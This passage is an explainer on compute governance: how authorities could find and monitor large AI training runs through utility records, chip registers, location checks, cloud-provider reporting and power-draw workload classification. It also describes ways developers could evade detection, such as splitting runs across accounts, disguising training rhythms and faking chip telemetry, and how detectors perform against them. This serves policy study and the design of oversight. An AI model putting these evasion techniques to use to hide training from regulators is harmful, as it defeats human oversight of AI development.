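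Infrared images can show whether equipment is running. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs of a Memphis data centre run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. The city's mayor said only 15 were on. Thermal images from another flight then showed 33 giving off heat.

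This was good evidence of a breach that a photograph or a permit file alone couldn't have shown. But the group already knew where the data centre was, and a turbine's exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air or water leaving a cooling system. Searching a whole country for warm roofs would be harder. The heat sensors on the American Landsat satellites can't pick out anything much smaller than 100 metres across, and a bitcoin mine gives off the same kind of heat as an AI cluster.

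Electricity companies have better information. A customer who wants 84 MW usually needs a new substation, and the utility studies the request long before supplying any power. It knows the address, the capacity and the hourly use. A law could make utilities report every data centre connection above, say, 5 MW, which would include the smaller sites in the table. A developer can avoid the utility by generating its own power, as xAI partly did, but it then needs a gas supply and usually an air-pollution permit. American data centres often need such permits for their backup diesel generators too, and some states publish them. The applicant may be an obscure subsidiary, so the authority would also need the power to ask who owns it.

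*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre from grid monitoring and satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods. It considers a government determined to conceal its activities, which could also control the utility and the permit office. A domestic authority that regulates commercial developers has an easier task, at least for the largest sites.

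### Making data centres report themselves

The European Union already identifies data centres through its energy efficiency rules, which require the owner or operator of any site with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to file a yearly report on matters such as energy, water, floor area and data traffic. A site at that threshold could hold about 280 Blackwell chips, which would need nearly 14 months to do 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore covers almost any single site where a developer might do a large training run.

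An assessment for the European Commission found that only about 36 percent of the data centres required to report had done so in the first round, which closed in September 2024. New reporting schemes often start with poor compliance, and some owners may not have known about the duty. But with so many reports missing, the authorities could not have inferred from a company's failure to file that it had something to hide.

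The scheme would need other changes before it could support a training gate. The reports don't include the number of AI chips, data centres used for defence are exempt, and the law keeps figures for individual sites confidential. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 May, so officials might not learn until May 2027 about a cluster that started work in January 2026. Requiring large sites to report before switching on their chips would be more useful, and officials could check those reports against utilities' customer lists.

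### A register of chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect it to be more reliable to track chips than to search for secret data centres. A covert site may be hard to detect, and several sites can work together as one, whereas the chips come from very few factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

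A register could start at the factory, where the manufacturer would record each chip's identity. Every later seller and buyer would report the transfer, as car dealers and owners do, and owners would also report when they moved or scrapped a chip. The authority could then add up the chips at each address and under each owner, and visit anyone with enough for a large training run. It would need a separate way to find chips that companies bought before the register existed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare their chips and inspectors visit to count them, then install cameras to make sure that none leave. This needs no new technology, but inspectors would need access to the buildings.

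Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

If the company has moved only 100 chips, the same check has a 26 percent chance of finding a gap. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect the loss of enough chips for a large training run, but it usually misses smaller losses. It also works only if the company can't prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a company with advance notice can remove incriminating equipment. It could also bring missing chips back for the day.

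### How chips escape

American export controls give some idea of how well paper records work when buyers want to evade the rules. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and sellers are supposed to know who their customers are. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. A register would have listed those chips under the names of the front companies, and each entry might have looked normal.

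Prosecutors have described other ways of hiding chip exports. In March 2026 the U.S. Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The indictment says the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers for auditors to inspect while the real ones were in China. Earlier investigations concerned more than $160 million in Nvidia chips, according to Vietnam Star. In that scheme, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that didn't exist. A Texas businessman pleaded guilty.

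Nobody knows how many advanced chips smugglers divert to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, cites an estimate of 140,000 in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. A 2025 study by the Center for a New American Security gives the same number as its middle estimate, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the chips were all as fast as H100s and in one place, 140,000 of them could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks, while 10,000 would need more than nine months. The smuggled chips are actually of several types and belong to many buyers, but the estimate still suggests that smugglers divert enough chips each year to matter for a rule about large training runs.

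More cases may follow. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

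All this evidence comes from controls that check the buyer at the time of sale and mostly do not track the chip afterwards. A register with regular inspections should work better. An American developer also has less reason to smuggle, because it can buy chips legally at home. It could simply meet a safety requirement, whereas avoiding the requirement by keeping chips off the register would take front companies, false invoices and the silence of many employees.

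### Checking where a chip is

Regulators could also check a chip's location remotely. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains a method that uses "landmark servers", which are trusted computers at known locations. A server sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). The greatest possible distance is therefore:

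distance in kilometres ≤ 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds. The chip can't be more than 750 kilometres from the server, because signals can't travel faster than light. Even at that speed, a round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take almost 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

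*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of the options, found such timing methods the most promising. They also appear to be cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and a former Intel engineer who thinks the necessary update to the chips' built-in software would take little work. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles and reports that a small team has demonstrated the method on H100s.

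The main security problem is that someone could extract the chip's private key, the secret number it uses to sign replies. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who has the key can fake the chip's location, for example by having a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. Extracting keys at scale would take skill, so they worry about this more when the opponent is a government.

Timing also works better for export control than for a training gate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbours. An authority could learn that 40,000 of a company's chips are near the same city, but inspectors would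 have to find out whether they are in one building. A location check also can't show what a chip is doing or who is using it, which matters when customers rent chips remotely.

Some chips will fail to respond because they are broken, unplugged or in storage. If this happens to 1 percent of a fleet of 100,000 in a given month, the authority will have 1,000 chips to investigate, possibly without any breach. It could reduce the burden by investigating only when many chips from one site stop responding at the same time. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster plans a bill under which nobody could operate an advanced chip without a licence, which the system would verify before the chip could connect. The system would then control the use of chips as well as detect breaches, and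 whoever ran it could shut down lawful work by mistake or on purpose.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced chips that leave the United States. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing objected. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the plan needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, but negotiators had not released the final text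 as of 4 December.

The bill doesn't insist on remote location checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certificates from an American company that it still controls all the chips
- location checks with a landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department chooses.

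Rehman quotes a March 2026 version of the bill that gives the department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement, and objects that "periodic" audits could follow a predictable schedule. If officials accepted certificates alone, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already get around. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* emphasises that the text can't be read as requiring a kill switch to disable chips remotely. The authority would learn that a chip had moved but would have to send someone to recover it.

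The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do it. According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation. Some supporters also have an interest in the outcome. Sputnik, citing NBC, names three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill and acknowledged that they develop location technology.

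Nvidia has since done part of this voluntarily. Its tool Fleet Intelligence lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, which would be enough for one very large training run. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain what happens to a firm that refuses.

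The Act would do little to enforce a training gate inside the United States, because it applies only to chips that go abroad. A developer could install 100,000 chips in a Texas data centre without having any duty under the Act. The same technology would work on chips used domestically, but Congress would have to pass another law to require it, and supporters would have to justify that law by the risks of training rather than by smuggling.

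### Training across many small sites

Rahman finds through modelling that developers could feasibly spread a large training run over many small sites, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. To counter this, he proposes protecting and encouraging whistleblowers, tracking chips, using forensic accounting, and basing registration rules on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power.

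Chip tracking helps because a register can show how many chips an owner has across all addresses. Forensic accounting can reveal large hardware purchases through invoices, loans and payments, even when no single delivery stands out. Both would be more effective if the law added together the chips of companies under common control.

Registering small clusters as well as large ones would burden many more lawful owners, including universities and hospitals. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as frontier development is legal. They think inspectors might need to monitor fairly small sites if an international agreement banned such development. A duty to secure a model's weights before training gives a developer much less reason to spread its chips across small sites than a ban would, so an authority enforcing that duty could begin with the large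 sites.

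## What cloud providers' records can show

A register of chip owners often doesn't show who is training a model, because many developers rent chips from cloud providers. Providers have to know who their customers are to bill them, and how many chips each customer wants so they can reserve them. These ordinary business records contain much of what an authority would need to find a large training run, and some exist before the run starts.

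### What a provider can observe

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe what a provider can learn without reading a customer's code or data. The customer has to say what type of chips it wants, how many and for how long. To look after its equipment, the provider also measures the speed of the network between servers, how much data enters and leaves, and how much electricity is used. Some providers record how busy each chip is.

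The number of chips and the length of the rental limit the size of a training run. Suppose a customer reserves 20,000 H100s for 60 days. The chips could do 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed, or about 4.1 × 10^25 at 40 percent of peak. From the reservation alone, the provider can tell that the customer could easily pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP but could reach California's 10^26 only by running the chips at nearly peak speed throughout.

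The network layout can suggest what a customer is using the servers for. In an ordinary large training run, the servers constantly exchange updates to the weights, so the developer needs fast links between all of them. A company that only runs a model to answer users' questions can spread the work over separate groups of servers. Payment records can connect accounts that look unrelated, for instance when two companies with different names pay from the same bank account.

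### Identifying customers, reporting them and refusing them

The law could require a provider to check who its customers are, much as a bank does when someone opens an account. The provider would verify a company's name, address and source of payment, and find out who ultimately owns it, in case it is a front company.

Providers would have a separate duty to tell the authority whenever a customer's computing use passed a set threshold, without judging whether the use was lawful. The authority could then compare these reports with the training runs that developers had declared, and question any customer with a large rental and no matching declaration.

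A provider can also refuse service or cut it off, which would stop a run within minutes and without a site visit. But a mistake would stop lawful work just as quickly, and the provider would lose revenue. It would be safer to base refusal on a simple document. For example, a provider could accept a reservation for more than 10,000 chips only if the customer showed a receipt for the legally required notice. The provider wouldn't have to assess the developer's security, and a developer that hadn't filed the notice couldn't start.

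### What American law requires

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers anonymously. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 extended this effort to the training of large AI models. The department's draft rule of January 2024 would have made providers collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

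In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan argued at the time that providers could already measure and control each customer's computing through normal billing. The department appears never to have finalised the rule. Even if it had, an American developer could have rented any number of chips without appearing in a report.

Export controls also left a gap, because the department's export-control office, BIS, decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that renting out computing power isn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an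 Indonesian data centre. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips could do 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days.

The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two senators had introduced their own version a month earlier, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, calls that version's definition of cloud services too narrow. The Act was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and doesn't appear to have become law since. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would allow, but not require, providers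 to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has meanwhile used its existing power over the chips themselves. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Operators have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

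"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the limit is about 760 chips. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than a year on that many chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, so a company can't avoid the limit by using a few hundred chips at each of one operator's linked sites.

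The rule makes foreign data centres vet their customers, but its requirements depend on where a customer is based, not on what it trains or how safely. Like the Chip Security Act, it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. No federal rule appears to require an American cloud provider to report that an American developer has rented enough chips for a frontier training run.

### Runs split among accounts

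Any reporting threshold gives a developer a reason to divide a training run into parts that each stay below it. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports to the authorities. A developer might use one account to continue training from another's unfinished weights, or use several accounts to train copies of the model at the same time and combine their updates. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed detecting such evasion among the field's unsolved problems.

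If a developer splits a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP equally among five cloud providers, each sees only 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so none has to report it under a threshold of 10^26. To detect the run, providers would have to report much smaller jobs, and someone would have to work out which ones belong together.

Seferis and Fist propose a way to do this. They assume that fewer than ten providers could host a frontier training run, and that these providers verify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a model that took three years or more would be out of date.

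Seferis and Fist's method first sorts each customer's jobs by total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between servers. It classifies a job as training if the job reaches the limit on all three measures or the customer declares it to be training. It classifies other jobs that reach one or two limits as potential training and ignores the rest. If the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 for total operations, so that the parts of a split training run still reach it.

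The next step is to add up the operations in the customer's remaining jobs over every possible period. Jobs that run one after another count toward the same total, but jobs that run at the same time are combined only if they exchange a lot of data. The authority inspects the customer if the total reaches 10^26 operations, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach that number within three or four years.

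### How well the method would work

Seferis and Fist reason through ways to evade the method but do not test it on real cloud records. They expect it to catch a training run that a developer splits into successive jobs, because splitting changes neither the total computation nor the average speed. They also expect it to catch training disguised as a chatbot service with fake internet traffic, because the developer still has to run all the operations that training requires.

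Copies that train at the same time are harder to link. In experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, researchers cut the communication between sites about 500-fold, though only for models of up to a billion parameters on 32 chips. Suppose the copies of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would normally exchange 810 gigabytes after each of a million steps. A 500-fold cut would leave about 1.6 million gigabytes in total, or about 200 megabytes a second for 90 days. A busy video service might send that much, so volume alone would be weak evidence. But Seferis and Fist point out that the exchanges would come at regular intervals, which a provider could recognise.

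Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they give no detection probability or false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate could be high. About 1,100 H100s running at peak speed are fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in three years, so the method would flag a company that rented 2,000 of them for a week. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because few companies can afford frontier training, but many more can afford to rent 1,100 chips.

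The assumption about the number of providers is also doubtful. Fewer than ten may be able to host a whole frontier run, but a developer that splits its run can use smaller providers. The method adds up each customer's jobs separately, so it relies on the identity checks to reveal when several front companies are acting for the same customer.

Two trends could further weaken detection from cloud providers' records. First, Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. Authorities would have to keep lowering the limits, and would then flag more lawful customers. The second and greater threat is training that needs almost no communication, for example if developers could train the parts of a model separately and join them at the end. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail in that case, and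 suggest that authorities might then need chips that can prove what they have run.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less optimistic. It finds that training methods that need little communication already make it much more feasible to split a training run. It also finds that detection will be difficult unless providers share information, and that work on identity checks is moving too slowly. But the largest public examples are still well below the frontier. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold.

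### The RAND study

In June 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study that models the search for large training runs in the cloud as a game. The developer chooses how to arrange its computing and the overseer chooses what to look for, each anticipating the other. The study found gaps that a developer could use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts the study's example of BLOOM, an openly published language model from 2022. BLOOM's training took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and in theory a developer could have hidden it by splitting it into 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

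A job of 10^22 FLOP takes ten H100s about 29 days, an ordinary rental for a university group or a small company. No provider could investigate every customer of that size. But a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 10,000 such jobs, and someone would have to open the accounts, pay for them and coordinate the work. The example is therefore stronger evidence that cloud records could not be used to enforce a threshold near 10^23 FLOP than that a developer could hide a frontier run by splitting it into small jobs. A developer could use fewer, larger jobs, but Seferis and Fist's method would count those.

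### Privacy and commercial secrets

Reporting large rentals would affect few people's privacy. At $3 an hour for each chip, renting 1,100 H100s costs about $2.4 million a month, and the provider can report the rental without looking at the customer's data. Identity checks would affect many more people. To discover that hundreds of small accounts belong to one developer, providers would have to verify the identities of hundreds of thousands of small customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

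Developers have more to lose from the reports than ordinary users do. A rival who saw a reservation for 50,000 chips starting in March could estimate when the next model will arrive and how large it might be. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also develop their own models, so if providers shared reports with each other, they would learn about their competitors' plans. Seferis and Fist suggest using codes instead of customers' names, but a code does little to hide a customer's identity when only a handful of companies rent that many chips. It would be better for providers to report only to a public authority.

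A provider may also be reluctant to report a customer that pays it billions of dollars. The law would need to penalise providers that fail to report, and the authority could look for unreported activity by comparing a provider's reports with its invoices and electricity use.

### Providers in other countries

A developer can rent from a provider that the authority has no power over. If the developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four providers and one is in a country that doesn't share reports, the authority sees only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run appears to fall below a 10^26 threshold. Seferis and Fist consider securing international cooperation the main obstacle to a reporting system, ahead of any technical problem.

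The United States can pressure foreign providers because they want American chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to such chips. Under the November rule, BIS can threaten to cut off future supplies to a company like this. Most other governments cannot make a comparable threat, and the American threat has little effect on a provider that uses Chinese chips.

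### Developers that own their data centres

Cloud records don't help when a developer trains on its own computers. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres on chips it designed, and Meta and xAI also have their own large clusters. These companies can start a training run by assigning chips internally, without opening an account, signing a rental contract or telling another company.

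A developer may also lease a building and install its own chips. The landlord then knows how much power the building uses, but perhaps not what equipment is inside. A law could treat a company's data centre division as a provider and make it report the research division's jobs in the same form as a cloud company would. The authority would then receive the same kind of information about every large developer, but those that own their chips would be reporting on themselves, and there would be no customer's payment or contract to check their reports against.

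## Telling training from other work in a known data centre

Even a developer that owns its chips has to power them, and large training runs use electricity in a distinctive pattern. Once an authority has found a cluster, it could look for this pattern to learn whether the chips are training a model or doing something else. Inferring the type of job from outside signals such as power draw is called workload classification.

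### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, each chip works on its own share of a batch of text. The chips then exchange results so that they all begin the next batch with the same weights. No chip can continue until the exchange finishes, so thousands of them calculate and then wait together. Calculating takes more power than waiting, so the whole site's electricity use rises and falls with every batch.

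*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle to study its effects on the grid. In the model, the cycle lasts about a second, calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of that time, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. A run that draws 100 MW while calculating would therefore fall to about 70 MW and recover roughly once a second. But big clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026).

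Chips serving users have no such common rhythm. Each chip draws a burst of power when it reads a prompt and less when it writes the answer, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) shows these swings repeating even when demand is steady. But requests reach different chips at different times, so the swings mostly cancel out. If 10,000 chips each swing by 300 W, the total swings by 3 MW when they move in step but typically by only 30 kW when they move independently, because independent swings add up in proportion to the square root of the number of chips.

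### A meter on the building's power supply

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that an inspector might attach to a data centre's power supply. In one version, a large training run took 90 percent of the computing load and several small training jobs took the rest. In the other, a service answering users' requests replaced the large run. The researchers tested whether software could distinguish the two using five minutes of readings.

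The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every cycle waits for the slowest chip, and heat or a faulty part can slow that chip down. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar that can follow a moving signal. The software divides the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

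score = average strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency

Training produces a strong signal whose frequency changes slowly, so a path that follows it incurs only a small penalty. The penalty is large for a path that follows the peaks from serving users, because their frequency jumps around. The software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that is reached in only 1 percent of recordings without the large training run.

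At this 1 percent false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut the detection rate to 32 percent, so the hourly figures that utilities keep would be useless for this purpose.

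A developer might also split a run among several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose looking for sites whose power moves together, using the one-second readings that grid operators already collect. They calculate how much of the variation the sites have in common. If every pair of N sites has the same correlation ρ, this share is:

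(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

For three sites, the share is 0.33 if they are uncorrelated and 0.87 if the correlation between them is 0.8. The researchers tested the method on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. The method would probably work less well against training methods in which the sites rarely communicate.

### Disguised runs

Kimpson, Baker and Graham also tried eight ways of disguising a training run from the building's meter. Most barely affected detection. The most effective made the run's rhythm extremely irregular and hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings.

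A frontier run lasts for weeks, however, so an authority can combine the evidence from many recordings. For each one, the researchers' test finds p, the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high, and converts it into a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A score in the top 1 percent gives a multiplier of 5, while a middling score gives about 0.7. The test multiplies these numbers together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five top-1-percent scores in a row, or 25 minutes of readings, would be enough.

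The limit of 1,000 is meant to keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1 percent, however long the test runs. In simulations, the test caught 44 percent of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13 percent, the evidence didn't build up over time, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

Irregular training is also inefficient. In experiments with a small language model, the disguise that was hardest to detect required 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. Another required 267 percent more, and the test still caught every run that used it within six hours. If the 93 percent figure applied to frontier models, a 29-day run on 40,000 Blackwell chips would take 56 days. But the experimental model had only 30 million parameters, and the extra compute required could be quite different for a model thousands of times larger.

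At that price, a developer might hide a run to get around a ban, but hardly to avoid securing its weights.

### False alarms when hidden training is rare

Suppose an authority monitors 1,000 clusters whose owners have declared no large training runs. Ten of the clusters are secretly training with the best disguise, and the authority starts a new test at every cluster each day. On the first day, the test detects about 9 of the 10 hidden runs and raises about 1 false alarm among the other 990 clusters. An inspector who responds to an alarm that day will probably find a breach.

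The proportion gets worse with time, because the authority has already found most of the hidden runs while honest clusters continue to produce false alarms:

990 clusters × 0.001 × 365 days ≈ 360 false alarms a year

Each compliant cluster would have a false alarm about once every three years. This is tolerable if officials respond first by requesting the cluster's job schedule, since they would send about one request a day. Searching innocent companies' premises 360 times a year would be much harder to justify.

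Combining the recordings is still far better than reacting to each one. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate for five-minute recordings, reacting to each one would produce about 2,850 false alarms a day across the 990 honest clusters.

The authority could also run one continuous test at each cluster instead of restarting it every morning. In theory, this would limit the false alarms to about one in total. But ordinary work gradually shrinks the product of the multipliers, so after months of it the test would react slowly to a new training run. Restarting the test every day keeps it sensitive but causes more false alarms.

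False alarms at real sites would also be less evenly spread than in this example. A site with an unusual but lawful load might set off the test every day, which could push the total well above 360. But officials would soon learn the cause and could adjust the test for that site.

### Readings from the chips themselves

Nvidia's chips already report their own power use, temperature, memory use and data traffic. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training and other work, such as inference, cryptocurrency mining and scientific computing. They built a classifier of 400 decision trees from labelled examples and tested it on 30-second stretches of runs left out of those examples. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook about 3 percent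 of other work for training.

Training is hard to hide from these readings partly because training on a token takes three times as much computation as just processing it. A developer can't avoid this extra computation, even by spreading it out.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each one. New disguises sometimes evaded it almost completely. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught every run that used it. Disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked were the hardest to detect. Without training on examples of them, it detected 43 percent of one family and 87 percent of another. An authority would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

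Training spread over several chips was much easier to catch. It was detected at least 99.6 percent of the time, even with an unfamiliar disguise. This is encouraging because frontier training runs need thousands of chips, but the largest test used only eight.

A 3 percent error rate would also matter more at that scale. If 40,000 chips were all serving users, the classifier might wrongly flag 1,200 of them at any moment. The authority could ignore scattered flags and respond only when most of the chips appeared to be training. This would fail if every chip ran the same unusual service, because the classifier could then mistake all of them for training chips.

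The greater problem is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so a developer could invent them or replay old readings from a day when its chips were serving users. Rahman and Tajdari's results for such a developer assume that the chips protect the readings from tampering, that the connection to the inspector is signed, and that the developer can't replace the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring software do not yet exist. The method is more practical in the cloud, where the provider controls the machines and could use it to check what a customer is running.

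### Sensors that inspectors own

Inspectors could avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching their own sensors to the chips' power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200, recording 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy from five seconds of readings. They also tested it on four ways of disguising training, each time without training it on examples of that disguise. It detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding a rule raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

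A classifier of this kind has to learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything different. On a single H200, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

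The weak point is the original recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor treats training as normal and raises no alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, and later run a known training job to check that the alarm still works. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation. The operator may have run a lawful job and forgotten to declare it.

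This monitor would need to raise fewer false alarms before anyone could use it on every chip in a large cluster. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 40,000 chips would produce about 4,500 an hour, although the test was too short to give more than a rough rate. Inspectors could monitor only 100 chips, but the operator would see which cables had sensors and could keep those chips on declared work. If a meter covered the whole building, the operator would have no unmonitored chips there to move the training to.

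### When the pattern misleads

A power meter can detect the rhythm of training but cannot show whether a load with that rhythm is training a model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five loads that had a similar cycle but trained no model, including a power-control system that switched on and off and a service that received requests at regular intervals. Three detection methods each flagged all five at least 97 percent of the time. The weather-forecasting program in Koonin's comparison also alternates between calculating and exchanging data, and could look like training if its steps took about a second.

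Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, making training look like serving users, because the model spends much of the run generating answers. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that generation took 49 to 58 percent of the time in each training step, and *History Rhymes* (2025) gives 84 and 91 percent for two other models. Developers often put generation and weight updates on separate machines, according to *ReFlow* (2026). An inspector who metered only the generating machines would conclude that they were serving users. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate training data, so the inspector could miss a large part of the legally relevant total. Neither of the two main studies included reinforcement learning among its training runs.

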